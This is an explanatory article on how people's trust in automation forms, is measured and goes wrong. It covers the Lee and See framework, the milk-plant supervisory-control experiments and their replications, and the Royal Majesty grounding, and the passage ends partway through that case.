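# Learned trust in automated and autonomous systems: how experience and context shape it, and how it goes wrong

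## Trust, reliance and calibration: the basic concepts

Trust in automation is a subject within psychology and engineering that concerns how people come to depend on machines that do part of their work, and when they are right to do so. Suppose an employee photographs her travel receipts, and an app reads the amounts and fills in her expenses claim. She can submit the claim as it stands or first compare the figures with the receipts. Checking takes ten minutes and may find nothing wrong, but if she does not check and the app has read a 1 as a 7, she will have submitted a false claim under her own name. She does not know how the app recognises digits, and she cannot find out whether the figures are right without doing the work the app was meant to save her, so she decides whether to check based on how much she trusts it.

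Lee and See (2004) gave the field its usual vocabulary in *Trust in Automation*. They use "automation" broadly, for technology that selects or transforms information, makes decisions or controls a process. This includes an autopilot, the receipts app and an AI agent, meaning an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. Machines that regulate themselves are centuries old, but the personal computer of the 1980s put complex and flexible automation in front of large numbers of people, as Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) point out in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*. Research soon followed on whether those people trusted it too much or too little. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, start their history of the question with the computer-based decision aids of the early 1980s, whose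 users tended to accept advice even when it was clearly wrong. In 1987 Muir published a model for bringing users' trust into line with what such aids could do.

### From belief to action

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" where the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. The agent may be a machine or another person. If the employee knew that every figure was right, or if a wrong figure could not harm her, she would have no need to trust the app. Reliance, by contrast, is the behaviour of leaving a task to a system or acting on its output. When the employee submits the form unchecked, she relies on the app whether or not she trusts it.

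Lee and See connect the attitude with the behaviour using a scheme from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. The employee starts with beliefs, such as that the app got last month's receipts right, and perhaps that a colleague had trouble with it. From these beliefs she forms an attitude, her trust, which contains feeling as well as judgement. Her trust inclines her towards an intention, such as submitting without checking, and she acts on it if circumstances allow.

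In Lee and See's model, trust combines with workload, perceived risk, self-confidence and the effort of engaging the automation to form an intention to rely on it. An employee in a hurry may submit an app's figures even though she partly doubts them. Another may think the app is accurate but type the amounts in by hand because its menus annoy her. Someone who intends to rely on automation may still be unable to if there is no time to switch it on or somebody has configured it wrongly.

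How much people rely on automation depends a good deal on their confidence in themselves, which is not always well founded. Lee and See describe a study by Kantowitz and colleagues in which a navigation aid's mistakes lowered trust and reliance more among drivers in a city they knew, who were surer of finding their own way. In an experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens, participants had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was modelled on their own performance and was exactly as good.

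In research on organisations, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) proposed a rival definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which makes it an intention. *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) shows that the two definitions are more compatible than they appear. In its example, a driver says she trusts her navigation system to find the best route at rush hour, but she stays on her usual road. What she says expresses an attitude, and she forms the intention her driving expresses only after comparing how she expects to do with the system and without it. Lee and See keep the word "trust" for the attitude because intentions and actions also depend on workload, self-confidence and other factors, and a researcher who calls the combined result trust can no longer tell what trust contributed.

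### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capability, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of it. The terms for the corresponding behaviour come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, and disuse is neglecting or rejecting it when it would help. Lee and See's example of misuse is an Airbus A320 whose pilots trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it flew the aircraft into a crash. For disuse, they cite paper mills where some operators rejected the automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Complacency is a common form of misuse in which a person monitors an automated system less than its failure rate and the stakes call for.

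Trust can be well calibrated for one part of a system and poorly calibrated for another. Suppose the receipts app reads 95% of printed receipts correctly and 60% of handwritten ones, and the employee trusts it equally on both. Suppose also, as a simplification, that her trust can be measured as the percentage of readings she expects to be right. If she expects 95%, her trust is well calibrated for print but 35 points too high for handwriting. If she expects 60%, it is well calibrated for handwriting but too low for print, and she will check a hundred printed receipts to find five errors. If half her receipts are printed and half are handwritten, and she expects 77.5%, she is right about the app's overall accuracy, but her trust is still 17.5 points too low for print and 17.5 points too high for handwriting.

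Because she trusts the app equally on printed and handwritten receipts, she is likely to miss errors she has time to catch. Suppose she files 100 receipts of each kind in a year and has time to check 100 in all. The app will misread about 5 printed receipts and 40 handwritten ones. She has no reason to favour either pile, and if she checks 50 from each, she will catch about 22 of the 45 errors. If she spent the same time checking only the handwritten pile, she would catch about 40.

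Lee and See have two terms for what is wrong with her trust. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Hers is very poor, since she trusts the app equally despite a 35-point difference in its accuracy. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular part or state of the system. Functional specificity concerns the system's separate functions and modes, and hers is low because she has one opinion of the app as a whole. If she instead expected the app to be 80% accurate on print and 75% on handwriting, her trust would be specific enough but still poorly resolved.

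Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in a system's performance over time. Suppose a scratch on the camera lens lowers the app's accuracy on printed receipts to 60% for several weeks, until she replaces the phone. Trust with high temporal specificity falls while the lens is scratched and then recovers. Trust with low temporal specificity stays near the level that fits the app's long-run average accuracy, so it is too high while the lens is scratched. The same applies when the surroundings change but the system does not, as when a camera works well in daylight and badly in a dim restaurant.

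Good calibration does not guarantee good decisions, because a person can judge a system accurately and still be wrong about the alternative. For this reason, Wisniewski and colleagues object to defining appropriate trust only by the match between trust and capability. A driver who knows exactly how good her navigation system is may still follow it when she should not, because she underrates her own knowledge of the roads. The objection is sound and also applies to the employee, who may be no better than the app at reading a waiter's handwriting. Mehrotra and colleagues found no agreed definition of appropriate trust in the literature, and note that the term is often confused with appropriate reliance.

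### What trust rests on

Lee and See sort the information behind trust into three bases, taken from earlier work by Lee and Moray. Performance is what the system does, including its record, reliability and competence at the task. Process is how the system works and whether that suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the present use falls within what they intended. The bases correspond roughly to ability, integrity and benevolence, the qualities that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman list for trust between people.

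People can reason from one basis of trust to another. An employee who learns that the app works by matching shapes to printed typefaces can infer that it will do badly on handwriting before she has seen it misread anything. She could reach the same conclusion from its performance alone, but only after seeing it make errors. According to Lee and See, trust tends to be stable when it has several bases and can be volatile when it has only one. The bases also have no fixed order. A new user may have a clear statement of what the machine is for but no experience with it, and in that case faith in its purpose comes first. Muir had expected faith to come last, with trust in a machine growing as trust between people often does, from predictability through dependability to faith.

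The usual philosophical objection to the idea of trusting machines also concerns purpose. Loyalty, goodwill and shared values are central to trust between people, and a machine has none of them because it has no intentions. On this view, a person can depend on a machine, as one depends on a bridge, but cannot trust it as one trusts a friend. Lee and See grant that automation lacks intentions, but reply that designers build a machine for a purpose, so it embodies their intentions. They add that people do attribute motives to machines, especially when the machines are sophisticated or speak.

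These replies are not equally strong. The first attributes the goodwill to the people who made the machine, which is reasonable, but it implies that part of what looks like trust in an app is trust in a company. The second describes what users do without showing that they are right to do it, and Lee and See themselves warn that human-like speech may create false expectations and so misplaced trust. The research programme is still defensible because its definition of trust requires only that the machine help a person towards a goal under uncertainty, which a machine can do without wishing anybody well. Some researchers define trust more broadly. Malle and Ullman, whose work *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) draws on, hold that trust in robots includes judgements of character as well as capability.

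Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan tested whether people trust machines and other people in the same way. Participants could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator, but the same controller ran the pump in both conditions. Trust fell quickly in both when the controller's performance declined. But participants' trust in their partner predicted delegation better when they thought it was a machine, and how trustworthy they thought they themselves appeared mattered only when they thought it was a person. Lee and See report one possible explanation, that operators feel they share responsibility with a colleague but carry it alone with a machine. They conclude that researchers should be careful when applying findings about trust between people to machines.

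### Dispositional, situational and learned trust

Two people with the same app and the same receipts may trust it differently, and one person's trust may change from day to day. Hoff and Bashir's review *Trust in Automation* (2015) organised this variation into three layers. It covered 127 studies from 101 papers, dating from January 2002 to June 2013. It included only experiments in which people used an automated system to achieve a goal and researchers related trust, or behaviour connected with trust, to another variable. The three-layer division is older than the review. *Trust Calibration in IDEs* (Borg, 2024), a paper on AI tools for restructuring code, credits it to Marsh and Dibben.

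Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, regardless of the system. Culture, age, gender and personality all influence it. People with a more trusting disposition may be less prone to overtrust, according to a result cited by Lee and See. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman gave participants a questionnaire meant to measure a tendency towards complacency and then had them monitor automation of constant reliability. The high scorers detected 53.4% of its failures and the low scorers 18.7%. This result comes from one condition of one experiment, but it agrees with findings that people who readily trust others are also better at telling who deserves trust.

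Situational trust is the part that depends on present circumstances. *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024) lists the factors that affect it in Hoff and Bashir's model. Some come from the surroundings, namely task difficulty, workload and risk. Others come from the user, namely expertise in the subject and passing states such as mood and self-confidence. Lee and See's model includes several of the same factors, but it treats workload and self-confidence as separate from trust, combining with it to form the intention to rely. Hoff and Bashir count much of their effect as a change in trust. So if the employee checks fewer receipts on a busy Friday, Lee and See's model can explain this as a change in reliance while her trust held steady, and Hoff and Bashir's as a rise in her situational trust. A record of what she checked cannot show which explanation is right.

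Learned trust is trust based on experience and knowledge of a system. Hoff and Bashir divide it into initial learned trust, which the user brings to the first encounter, and dynamic learned trust, which changes during use. Initial learned trust draws on experience with similar products, the brand's reputation and what other people say. Hearsay can have a strong effect. People respond more slowly to warnings after a run of false alarms, but Bliss, Dunn and Fuller offset this slowing by spreading gossip that false alarms were rarer than they were.

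The dynamic part should come to matter most as experience accumulates. *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025), a theory paper from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, proposes, as a hypothesis for testing, that general beliefs about machines guide people when they know little about a particular system and matter less as they learn more about it.

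### Mental models and the loop between trust and use

As users learn about a system, they form a mental model, an internal picture of what the system does, how it works and where it fails. A mental model consists of beliefs about the system, which can be right or wrong, whereas trust is an attitude the user forms on the basis of those beliefs. In the Air Force paper, the mental model leads to attitudes, and attitudes lead to behaviour. Two employees may both know that the app has trouble reading handwriting, and one may trust it less because she has had a claim rejected. Two others may trust it equally, one because she knows its limits and keeps within them, the other because she has never thought about limits. The difference between these two will show only when they have a handwritten receipt to process.

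*Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) recounts Muir's early view that trust changes through experience as the user's mental model of the system changes. But no user has a complete model of a complicated system, and according to Lee and See, the main role of trust is to guide reliance when full understanding is not possible.

How much experience users get with a system, and of what kind, depends on how far they already trust it. Lee and See describe a loop in which trust leads to use, use produces evidence about the system, and the evidence changes trust. An employee who distrusts the app and types in every amount herself never sees what the app would have read, so her opinion of it stays the same even if the maker has since doubled its accuracy. An employee who trusts the app uses it constantly and could learn a great deal about it. But people monitor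 a trusted system less, so she may miss the occasional error, count it as a success, and trust the app more as a result.

The loop can therefore magnify small differences. Two people may begin with nearly the same trust, but one has just enough to try the automation while the other works by hand. After a few months, the first may rely on it for nearly everything while the second has given it up, and most of that gap will have come from the loop. Lee and See suggest this as one reason people differ so much in how far they trust automation.

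How far the loop can mislead operators depends on the type of automation. Operators can observe how well some systems perform without relying on them. If a display highlights possible targets, for example, the operator can ignore the highlights and still see whether they were right. But an operator can observe how well a pump controller performs only while it is running the pump, so an operator who has switched to manual control learns nothing more about it. Lee and See think this may be one reason why trust does not fully recover after a faulty controller improves.

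### Measuring trust

Trust is an attitude and cannot be observed directly, so researchers infer it from self-reports, behaviour or physiological signs, the three categories Kohn and colleagues use. Questionnaires are by far the most common method. They may ask a single question, such as how far the person trusts the system, or many questions about qualities such as its reliability and integrity. They are cheap, and they are the only practical way to measure a person's disposition to trust before they have used the machine. But they reduce a changing attitude to a number recorded at a few moments, and Kohn and colleagues complain that newcomers to the field too often invent their own scales without validating them.

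Behavioural measures record what people do: whether they accept the system's advice, hand a task to it, override it or check its output. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* favours these measures over questionnaires in real workplaces, where stopping people to fill in a form is too intrusive. Eye movements fall between behavioural and physiological measures. People watch a system less when they trust it, so tracking how often an operator looks at the automated display continuously indicates trust without interrupting the work. Heart rate, skin conductance and brain activity can also indicate trust from moment to moment, but measuring them, like eye tracking, usually requires special equipment.

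These measures should agree but often do not. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites one study, by Yu and colleagues, in which reported trust closely matched behaviour, and another, by Wiegmann and colleagues, in which people's estimates of a decision aid's reliability did not match their use of it. Studies of AI advice have found similar gaps.

Much of the disagreement arises because belief is only one influence on action. Questionnaires measure the attitude, or sometimes a mix of attitude and intention, since many scales ask about both, as *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* observes. Behaviour also depends on workload, risk and self-confidence, so people with quite different levels of trust can act in the same way. One employee may submit a form unchecked because she thinks the app is excellent, and another because the deadline is in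 five minutes. Eye tracking has a similar problem, because an operator may look away from a display out of trust or because something else has started flashing. A rise in reliance is good evidence of a rise in trust only if the experimenter has held the workload, the stakes and the alternatives constant.

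## A simulated milk plant: how trust falls after faults and recovers

Studying how trust affects behaviour requires a task in which people choose repeatedly between automatic and manual control while everything else stays the same. In the 1980s Muir and the psychologist Neville Moray set up such a task in a simulated milk plant. Moray and his doctoral student John Lee, who later co-wrote the Lee and See review, then used the plant to track trust from trial to trial, through both single-trial and persistent faults.

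### The plant

Raw milk runs into a vat, and a pump sends it through a heater to a valve that sorts it by temperature. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius counts as pasteurised and flows into the output vat. Hotter milk is burnt and goes to waste, and cooler milk returns to the first vat. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible without letting the first vat run dry.

These details come from Jieun Lee's 2020 thesis, *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, which describes a new version of the plant for repeating the original experiments. In this version, the operator always sets the steam by hand, but can either type in a flow rate for the pump or switch it to an automatic controller that matches the flow to the rate at which milk arrives. John Lee's experiments had three automatic controllers, so an operator could use one and reject another.

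Researchers call a task like this a microworld. It keeps the essential elements of a real system but leaves out enough of the complexity for an experimenter to control the rest. Running the plant is an example of supervisory control, which means starting, watching and adjusting a process that otherwise runs by itself. Pilots and power station operators do the same kind of work, but researchers can't put faults into a working power station to study how its staff react. In the simulation, they can put a fault into one component at a known moment and record every switch between manual and automatic control. The drawback is that operators have little at stake, since trusting the pump too much loses only simulated milk.

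### Muir's theory

Muir set out her theory in 1987 and developed it in 1994, combining two accounts of trust between people. The sociologist Bernard Barber had described trust as a set of expectations that the natural and moral order will persist, that other people are competent in their roles, and that they will meet their responsibilities, putting others' interests before their own where duty requires it. The psychologists Rempel, Holmes and Zanna had described how the basis of trust changes as a close relationship matures. Early on, trust rests on predictability, as each partner expects the other to keep behaving as they have so far. Later it rests on dependability, a judgement about what sort of person the partner is, and eventually on faith, the confidence that the partner will be caring in circumstances the couple has not yet met.

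Muir applied the same ideas to machines. A machine is predictable if it acts consistently in a given situation, and dependable if the operator can count on it as a whole. The operator has faith in it if she expects it to cope with situations she has no evidence about. In the milk plant, she might notice that the pump settles at the rate she sets, come to see it as dependable, and then leave it alone during a surge of milk larger than any she has seen it handle.

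This order makes some sense, because an operator must see the machine act several times before she can judge its disposition, and she needs some idea of its disposition before she can predict how it will behave in unfamiliar conditions. Zuboff found a similar progression in the field among workers adapting to new technology. They began with trial and error, came to understand how the technology operated, and then made a leap of faith. But the theory assumes that people can withhold trust until they have evidence, whereas an operator with a new controller has to decide on the first run whether to switch it on.

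### Muir and Moray's experiments

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, tested the theory on small groups of operators. The experiment that others later repeated used six male engineering students. They trained for at least seven sessions and had to score 80% before running nine plants that differed only in the pump. The pump could follow commands exactly, miss them by a constant amount, or miss them by a varying amount. Its display could be accurate, wrong by a constant amount, or wrong by a varying amount. Each combination made one plant, which each operator ran four times.

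As Muir had expected, the operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. It fell at any sign of incompetence, even one that had no effect on the plant's output. Distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component or to other plants. Their trust was therefore functionally specific only down to the level of whole components. Distrusting a whole component is reasonable if one defect is likely to affect everything it does, but it is a mistake if only a pump's gauge is broken and the pump itself works.

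Operators used the automation when they trusted it and did the job by hand when they didn't. The more they trusted it, the less they watched it. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (John Lee, 1992) later reported that other operators also monitored controllers more often when they distrusted them. These results support Lee and See's account of the loop between trust and use. But according to Jieun Lee's figures, Muir and Moray's operators had the pump on automatic only about 12% of the time, so the evidence linking trust to use comes from people who mostly ran the pump by hand.

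Small unpredictable faults damaged trust more than large constant ones. Suppose an operator wants a flow of 20 litres a second from a pump that always delivers 10% more than she requests. The pump is wrong by 2 litres a second, but once she notices the pattern, she can ask for 18.2 and get what she wants. Now suppose the pump misses by a random amount, typically 0.4 litres a second. These errors are much smaller, but she cannot correct for them because she does not know whether the next one will be too high or too low. Lee and See explain that operators can develop a strategy for dealing with a systematic fault, and trust can then grow even though the fault remains. This fits Riley's finding that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand.

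Trust developed in the reverse of the order Muir had predicted. Muir and Moray asked the operators to rate the pump's predictability, its dependability and their faith in it, and then checked which rating best predicted overall trust as the operators gained experience. Faith was the best predictor at first, then dependability, and finally predictability. Lee and See attribute this order to the written description of the automation's purpose, which the operators had read before they had much experience of what the automation did.

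### Following trust from trial to trial

Muir and Moray compared plants whose faults lasted the whole session. Lee and Moray (1992) studied how trust changes when a fault appears and when it goes away. They made a pump fail for one trial on one day and for every trial on another, and asked operators to rate their trust on a ten-point scale.

After the single failure, trust fell and took several trials to recover, although the pump was working again on the next trial. When the fault continued, trust kept falling for some time. It then rose while the fault was still present, as operators came to understand the problem and work around it, but it did not return to its earlier level. Operators lost trust only in the controller with the fault, as in Muir and Moray's experiments.

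Lee and Moray summed up these movements in an equation, which Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, write as follows:

Trust(t) = φ1 Trust(t−1) + A1 Performance(t) + A1 φ2 Performance(t−1) + A2 Fault(t) + A2 φ3 Fault(t−1) + a(t)

Here t is the trial number, so Trust(t) is trust on the present trial and Trust(t−1) is trust on the one before. The coefficient φ1 is the share of earlier trust that carries over. Performance(t) is how well the plant does on the present trial, and A1 is how much a unit of performance adds to trust. Fault(t) is the size of any fault, and A2 is its effect on trust, which is negative. The terms with φ2 and φ3 allow the previous trial's performance and fault to affect present trust directly, in addition to their effect through earlier trust. The last term, a(t), is any change in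 trust that the other terms don't explain.

Performance and faults have separate terms because an operator can lose trust in two ways. She may trust the plant less because a fault reduced its output. She may also trust it less after noticing a fault that didn't reduce output, as Muir and Moray's operators did.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose an operator's trust is steady at 8 out of 10, φ1 is 0.6, φ3 is zero, and output does not change. A fault on one trial lowers her trust by 2 points, to 6. On the next trial the fault is gone, but 0.6 of the loss carries over, so her trust is still 1.2 points below where it started. On the two trials after that, it is 0.72 and then 0.43 points below. If φ3 were 0.2 instead of zero, the fault would directly lower her trust by another 0.4 points on the trial after it occurred, leaving it 1.6 points down instead of 1.2.

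With the same numbers, trust keeps falling under a continuing fault because part of each loss carries over to the next trial. Her trust drops 2 points on the first faulty trial. On the second she loses another 2 and still carries 1.2 from the first, so she is 3.2 points down. The total loss reaches 3.92 on the third trial and 4.35 on the fourth, and it levels off at 5. The fault is equally bad on every trial, but her trust takes several trials to reflect how bad the pump has become.

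How fast this happens depends on φ1, which therefore measures temporal specificity. When φ1 is 0.6, half the effect of a single fault is gone after about one and a half trials. When it is 0.9, that takes between six and seven trials, and an operator whose trust changes so slowly will keep trusting a broken controller and later distrust a repaired one. A very low value is also a problem, because the operator would then judge the controller almost entirely by its latest trial.

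The equation can also account for the partial recovery of trust while a fault continues. Operators who learn to work around the fault raise the plant's output, which restores some trust through the performance term, but the fault term still holds trust down. Trust that stays low after a repair is harder to explain, because in the equation the effect of a past fault shrinks towards zero. In the example above, less than 0.3 points of the loss remain on the fourth trial after the fault.

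Dekarske and colleagues caution that the ratings behind the equation may have been tied closely to output because Lee and Moray told participants they would be assessing the plant's performance. In their own experiment, Dekarske and colleagues had 80 people search a grid for hidden targets alongside an automated searcher that reported 20%, 50% or 100% of the targets it found. For the group whose searcher changed in capability from trial to trial, a time-series model fitted the ratings better than a model that treated each trial separately, and it predicted the next rating moderately better. This supports the general idea that past trials affect current trust, but not any particular values for Lee and Moray's coefficients. Other researchers have replaced this kind of equation with Bayesian models, in which trust is a running estimate of the machine's reliability.

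### Trust and self-confidence

The 1992 equation describes how much people trust the plant, but not whether they will switch the controller on. In 1994, Lee and Moray studied that choice by comparing operators' trust in the automatic controllers with their confidence in running the plant by hand. The difference between the two mattered more than trust alone. Operators tended to use a controller when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves, and to work by hand when they did not.

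A small loss of trust can change what one operator does without changing what another does. Suppose three operators all rate their trust in the pump controller at 7 out of 10, but rate their confidence in their own skill at 5, 6.5 and 9. The first two use the controller and the third works manually. If a fault lowers each operator's trust to 6, only the second will switch to manual control, because her trust in the controller is now lower than her self-confidence.

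John Lee's thesis tested the idea with a time-series model of how much operators used the three controllers. The model combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's personal bias towards manual or automatic control, and it explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in use. These percentages do not show how well trust itself can be predicted, although they are sometimes quoted in support of the trust equation. A further experiment gave similar results under different faults, and the personal biases matched the operators' general attitudes to automation. The fit is impressive, but some of it comes from knowing each operator's bias, which Lee estimated from the same behaviour the model was meant to explain.

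People with more expertise are not always more self-confident. Riley compared pilots with students and found that the students were more self-confident and less inclined to hand tasks to automation. The pilots' greater familiarity with automation may explain this. A later dissertation, *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use*, notes that a small body of research had similar results. When people could turn automation on and off, a combination of trust and self-confidence influenced their choice, while the automation's accuracy and the difficulty of the task did not.

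Support from the newer plant is weaker. In Jieun Lee's experiment with engineering students, operators had the pump on automatic 31% of the time in sessions where they trusted the automatic control more than themselves, and 25% of the time in sessions where they trusted themselves more. The difference is in the expected direction but small, and the 90 sessions came from only ten people. Trust and self-confidence also tended to rise together as the students practised. If both rise equally, the gap between them stays the same, so an operator may trust a controller more each day without using it more.

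Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), in *The dynamics of trust*, found that participants who believed their partner was a person also delegated more when they thought they themselves appeared untrustworthy. Someone who expects a colleague to doubt her may hand over the pump to avoid being blamed for a mistake. She has no such worry with a machine, so her decision depends on whether she thinks she can do the job better.

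### Why switching to manual control can keep trust low

Lee and See point out that an operator on manual control learns nothing about the idle controller, which may explain why trust can stay low after a repair. Suppose an operator trusts the pump controller at 7 and her own skill at 6. A fault lowers her trust in the controller to 5, so she takes over by hand. Someone then repairs the controller. A few good trials under automatic control would restore most of her trust, but she is still running the pump by hand and sees only the results of her own work.

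Meanwhile she is getting better at the job. Jieun Lee cites evidence that self-confidence grows when people use manual control. If hers rises to 7.5, she will stay on manual even if a colleague's good report brings her trust in the controller back to 7. The fault lasted for one trial, but it has changed what she practises and what she sees, and both changes make her more likely to stay on manual.

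Operators watch distrusted automation more closely, but this helps only while the automation is running. Lee and See mention operators who get around this by knowingly sacrificing some of the system's performance to learn how it behaves. Such experiments are easy enough in a simulation, but in a real dairy one could ruin a batch of milk.

An operator may also return to automatic control because her own attempts at manual control have gone badly. Some of the engineering students in Jieun Lee's experiment had used the automatic pump in training and then tried manual control when the experiment itself began. They failed several times in a row, gave very low trust ratings, and went back to the automatic pump. Their confidence in themselves had probably fallen even further than their trust in the pump, but an observer who saw only their behaviour would have concluded that their trust had risen.

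None of these studies tested this explanation directly by comparing operators who had to keep using a repaired controller with operators who were free to abandon it, but some indirect evidence supports it. In some studies of automated driving, people who continued to experience the automation after a failure fully regained their trust. Fox and Boehm-Davis found that trust was more resilient when automation began reliable and got worse than when it began unreliable and improved. This could be because users who meet early faults stop using a system and so miss the improvement, although a bad first impression could have the same effect on people who keep using it.

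### The replications

Many later accounts of trust in automation draw on Muir and Moray's results, but no one published a full replication until 2021. Jieun Lee and colleagues recruited twelve male students in Japan and gave them the same nine kinds of plant. Three let the vat run empty and crashed the plant, which left nine students for the analysis. *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reported two more experiments, the second with engineering students like those in the original. In all three experiments, dependability was the best predictor of early trust. Muir's theory had said it would be predictability, though in her own data it was faith.

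Jieun Lee's thesis compares the original with the first replication and with an experiment on engineering students:

| | Muir and Moray | Lee, first replication | Lee, engineering students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators in the analysis | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Best predictor of overall trust | Faith, then dependability, then predictability | Dependability throughout | Dependability, except for faith at the end of training |
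| Time with the pump on automatic | 11.7% | 63.9% | 26.9% |
| Average performance score | 97.3 | 93.6 | 87.5 |
| Link between trust and automatic use | Strong | Moderate (r = 0.31) | None detected (r = 0.09) |

In the first replication, dependability ratings accounted for 90% of the variance in overall trust after the first use of the automatic pump. Faith accounted for 45% and predictability for 42%. Jieun Lee suggests that people who have grown up surrounded by automation approach a new machine differently from students of the 1980s. She may be right, but the participants also came from another country, answered a translated questionnaire and, unlike Muir and Moray's participants, could not earn a bonus. The design cannot separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the thirty years between the studies.

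Dependability may correlate strongly with trust partly because the two questions are so similar. For dependability, operators rated how far they could count on the pump to do its job, which is close to rating how far they trusted it. This overlap is a reason not to read much into dependability's lead, but it cannot explain why the original study gave a different result, since the replication adapted Muir and Moray's own questionnaire. Each analysis also included only six to ten people, and the three ratings tend to rise and fall together, so one or two unusual operators could change which rating correlates most strongly with trust.

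So little support remains for the idea that trust develops in a fixed order. The replications also count against the simplest version of Lee and See's explanation, that faith comes first when people read about a machine before using it, because the new participants had also studied a detailed manual. The setting may matter too. Jieun Lee contrasts these students, who could overlook small errors without serious consequences, with the professional rail operators in *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018), for whom predictability was an important part of trust.

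The finding about unpredictable faults replicated better. In the first replication, operators rated their trust at 83 out of 100 when the pump's display was accurate and at 75 when it was erratic. A constant error in the display did not reliably lower trust. The engineering students showed the same pattern. But errors in the pumping itself, which had lowered trust in the original study, had no reliable effect on overall trust in either experiment.

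This is a problem for calibration, because a constant pumping error harmed output the most. In the first replication, operators scored 91 on average with a pump that always delivered 10% too much, and 95 with one that missed by small random amounts. They evidently had not learned to compensate fully for the constant error, and most could not say which faults they had met. So the ability to work around a constant fault cannot fully explain why it reduces trust so little. A fluctuating number on a screen is also easier to notice than a pump that is always wrong by the same proportion.

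The link between trust and use is less certain than the original study suggested. It was moderate in the first replication and undetectable among the engineering students, and many other things affect the choice of control. The replications did not measure monitoring, so the finding that people watch trusted automation less still rests on the experiments by Muir and Moray and by John Lee. They also did not test Lee and Moray's account of how trust falls and recovers, because each fault lasted the whole time the operator ran that plant.

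## The grounding of the Royal Majesty: how long reliability weakens monitoring

In the simulated milk plant, operators watched the automation less the more they trusted it, but faults were frequent and no real milk was lost. Navigation equipment on a real ship can work for years without a serious fault. On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty, carrying 1,509 people from Bermuda to Boston, ran aground near Nantucket Island in clear weather and calm seas, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

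The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) lists the officers' overreliance on automation among the probable causes. The others were inadequate training, deficiencies in the equipment and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on several signs that the ship was off course.

### A silent change of mode

The ship could find its position by radio with either a GPS receiver, which used satellites, or a Loran-C receiver, which used transmitters on land. The autopilot could use only one at a time, and the crew normally chose GPS. The autopilot steered along a programmed route and corrected for wind and current, while a radar screen showed the ship's position on a map of the route.

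The ship left port at about noon on 9 June. At 12:52 the GPS receiver lost its satellite signal because the antenna cable had separated at its connection. The signal returned briefly at about 13:09 and was permanently lost by 13:12. The receiver switched automatically to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading. These estimates did not account for the sideways push of wind and current.

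The receiver chirped for one second and showed the letters DR (dead reckoning) and SOL (no valid satellite solution) on its small screen. But the receiver stood in the chart room behind the main console, where the officer on watch could not easily see or hear it, and the installer had not connected its external alarm. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to check for that mark. The autopilot therefore treated the dead-reckoning estimates as satellite positions, and the map continued to show the ship on its route.

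Wind and sea pushed the ship to the west-south-west. After 33 hours it was 17 miles off its route, so it had drifted at about half a knot on average. It was sailing at 14 to 19 knots.

### Checks that repeated the error

The officers checked the ship's position by plotting it on a paper chart every hour, and the master, who commanded the ship, visited the bridge to look at the chart and the map. But the positions on both came from the same GPS receiver, so they agreed no matter how far the ship had drifted.

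An alarm on the autopilot had a similar weakness. It sounded if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead-reckoning estimate. The test was useful while the receiver had a satellite signal. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both positions came from the same compass and speed log, so they did not differ enough to trigger the alarm.

| Check | What it compared | Why it did not reveal the drift |
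|---|---|---|
| Hourly plot on the chart | GPS position and planned route | The GPS position was wrong |
| Position alarm | GPS position and autopilot's estimate | Both used the same compass and speed log |
| Loran-C | GPS position and a position from land transmitters | The officers made no deliberate comparison |
| Depth alarm | Depth under the keel and a set minimum | The minimum was 0 metres, the harbour setting |
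| Buoys | Buoys at sea and buoys on the map | One officer misidentified a buoy and another never saw the next |

Loran-C could have exposed the error, since it was working and gave the correct position at the site of the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared it with GPS at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found the two about a mile apart. His testimony is hard to accept, because soon afterwards the ship passed a buoy that lay about 17 miles west of its planned route. The depth alarm, at its usual setting of 3 metres, might also have warned the officers as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

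### The signs the officers explained away

At about 18:45 on 10 June, the chief officer saw an object on the radar and took it for the buoy that marks the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. It was probably a different buoy, but it appeared when and where he expected the right one. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by sight, but he thought the GPS and the map made this unnecessary. When the master asked whether the ship had passed the buoy, the chief officer said it had.

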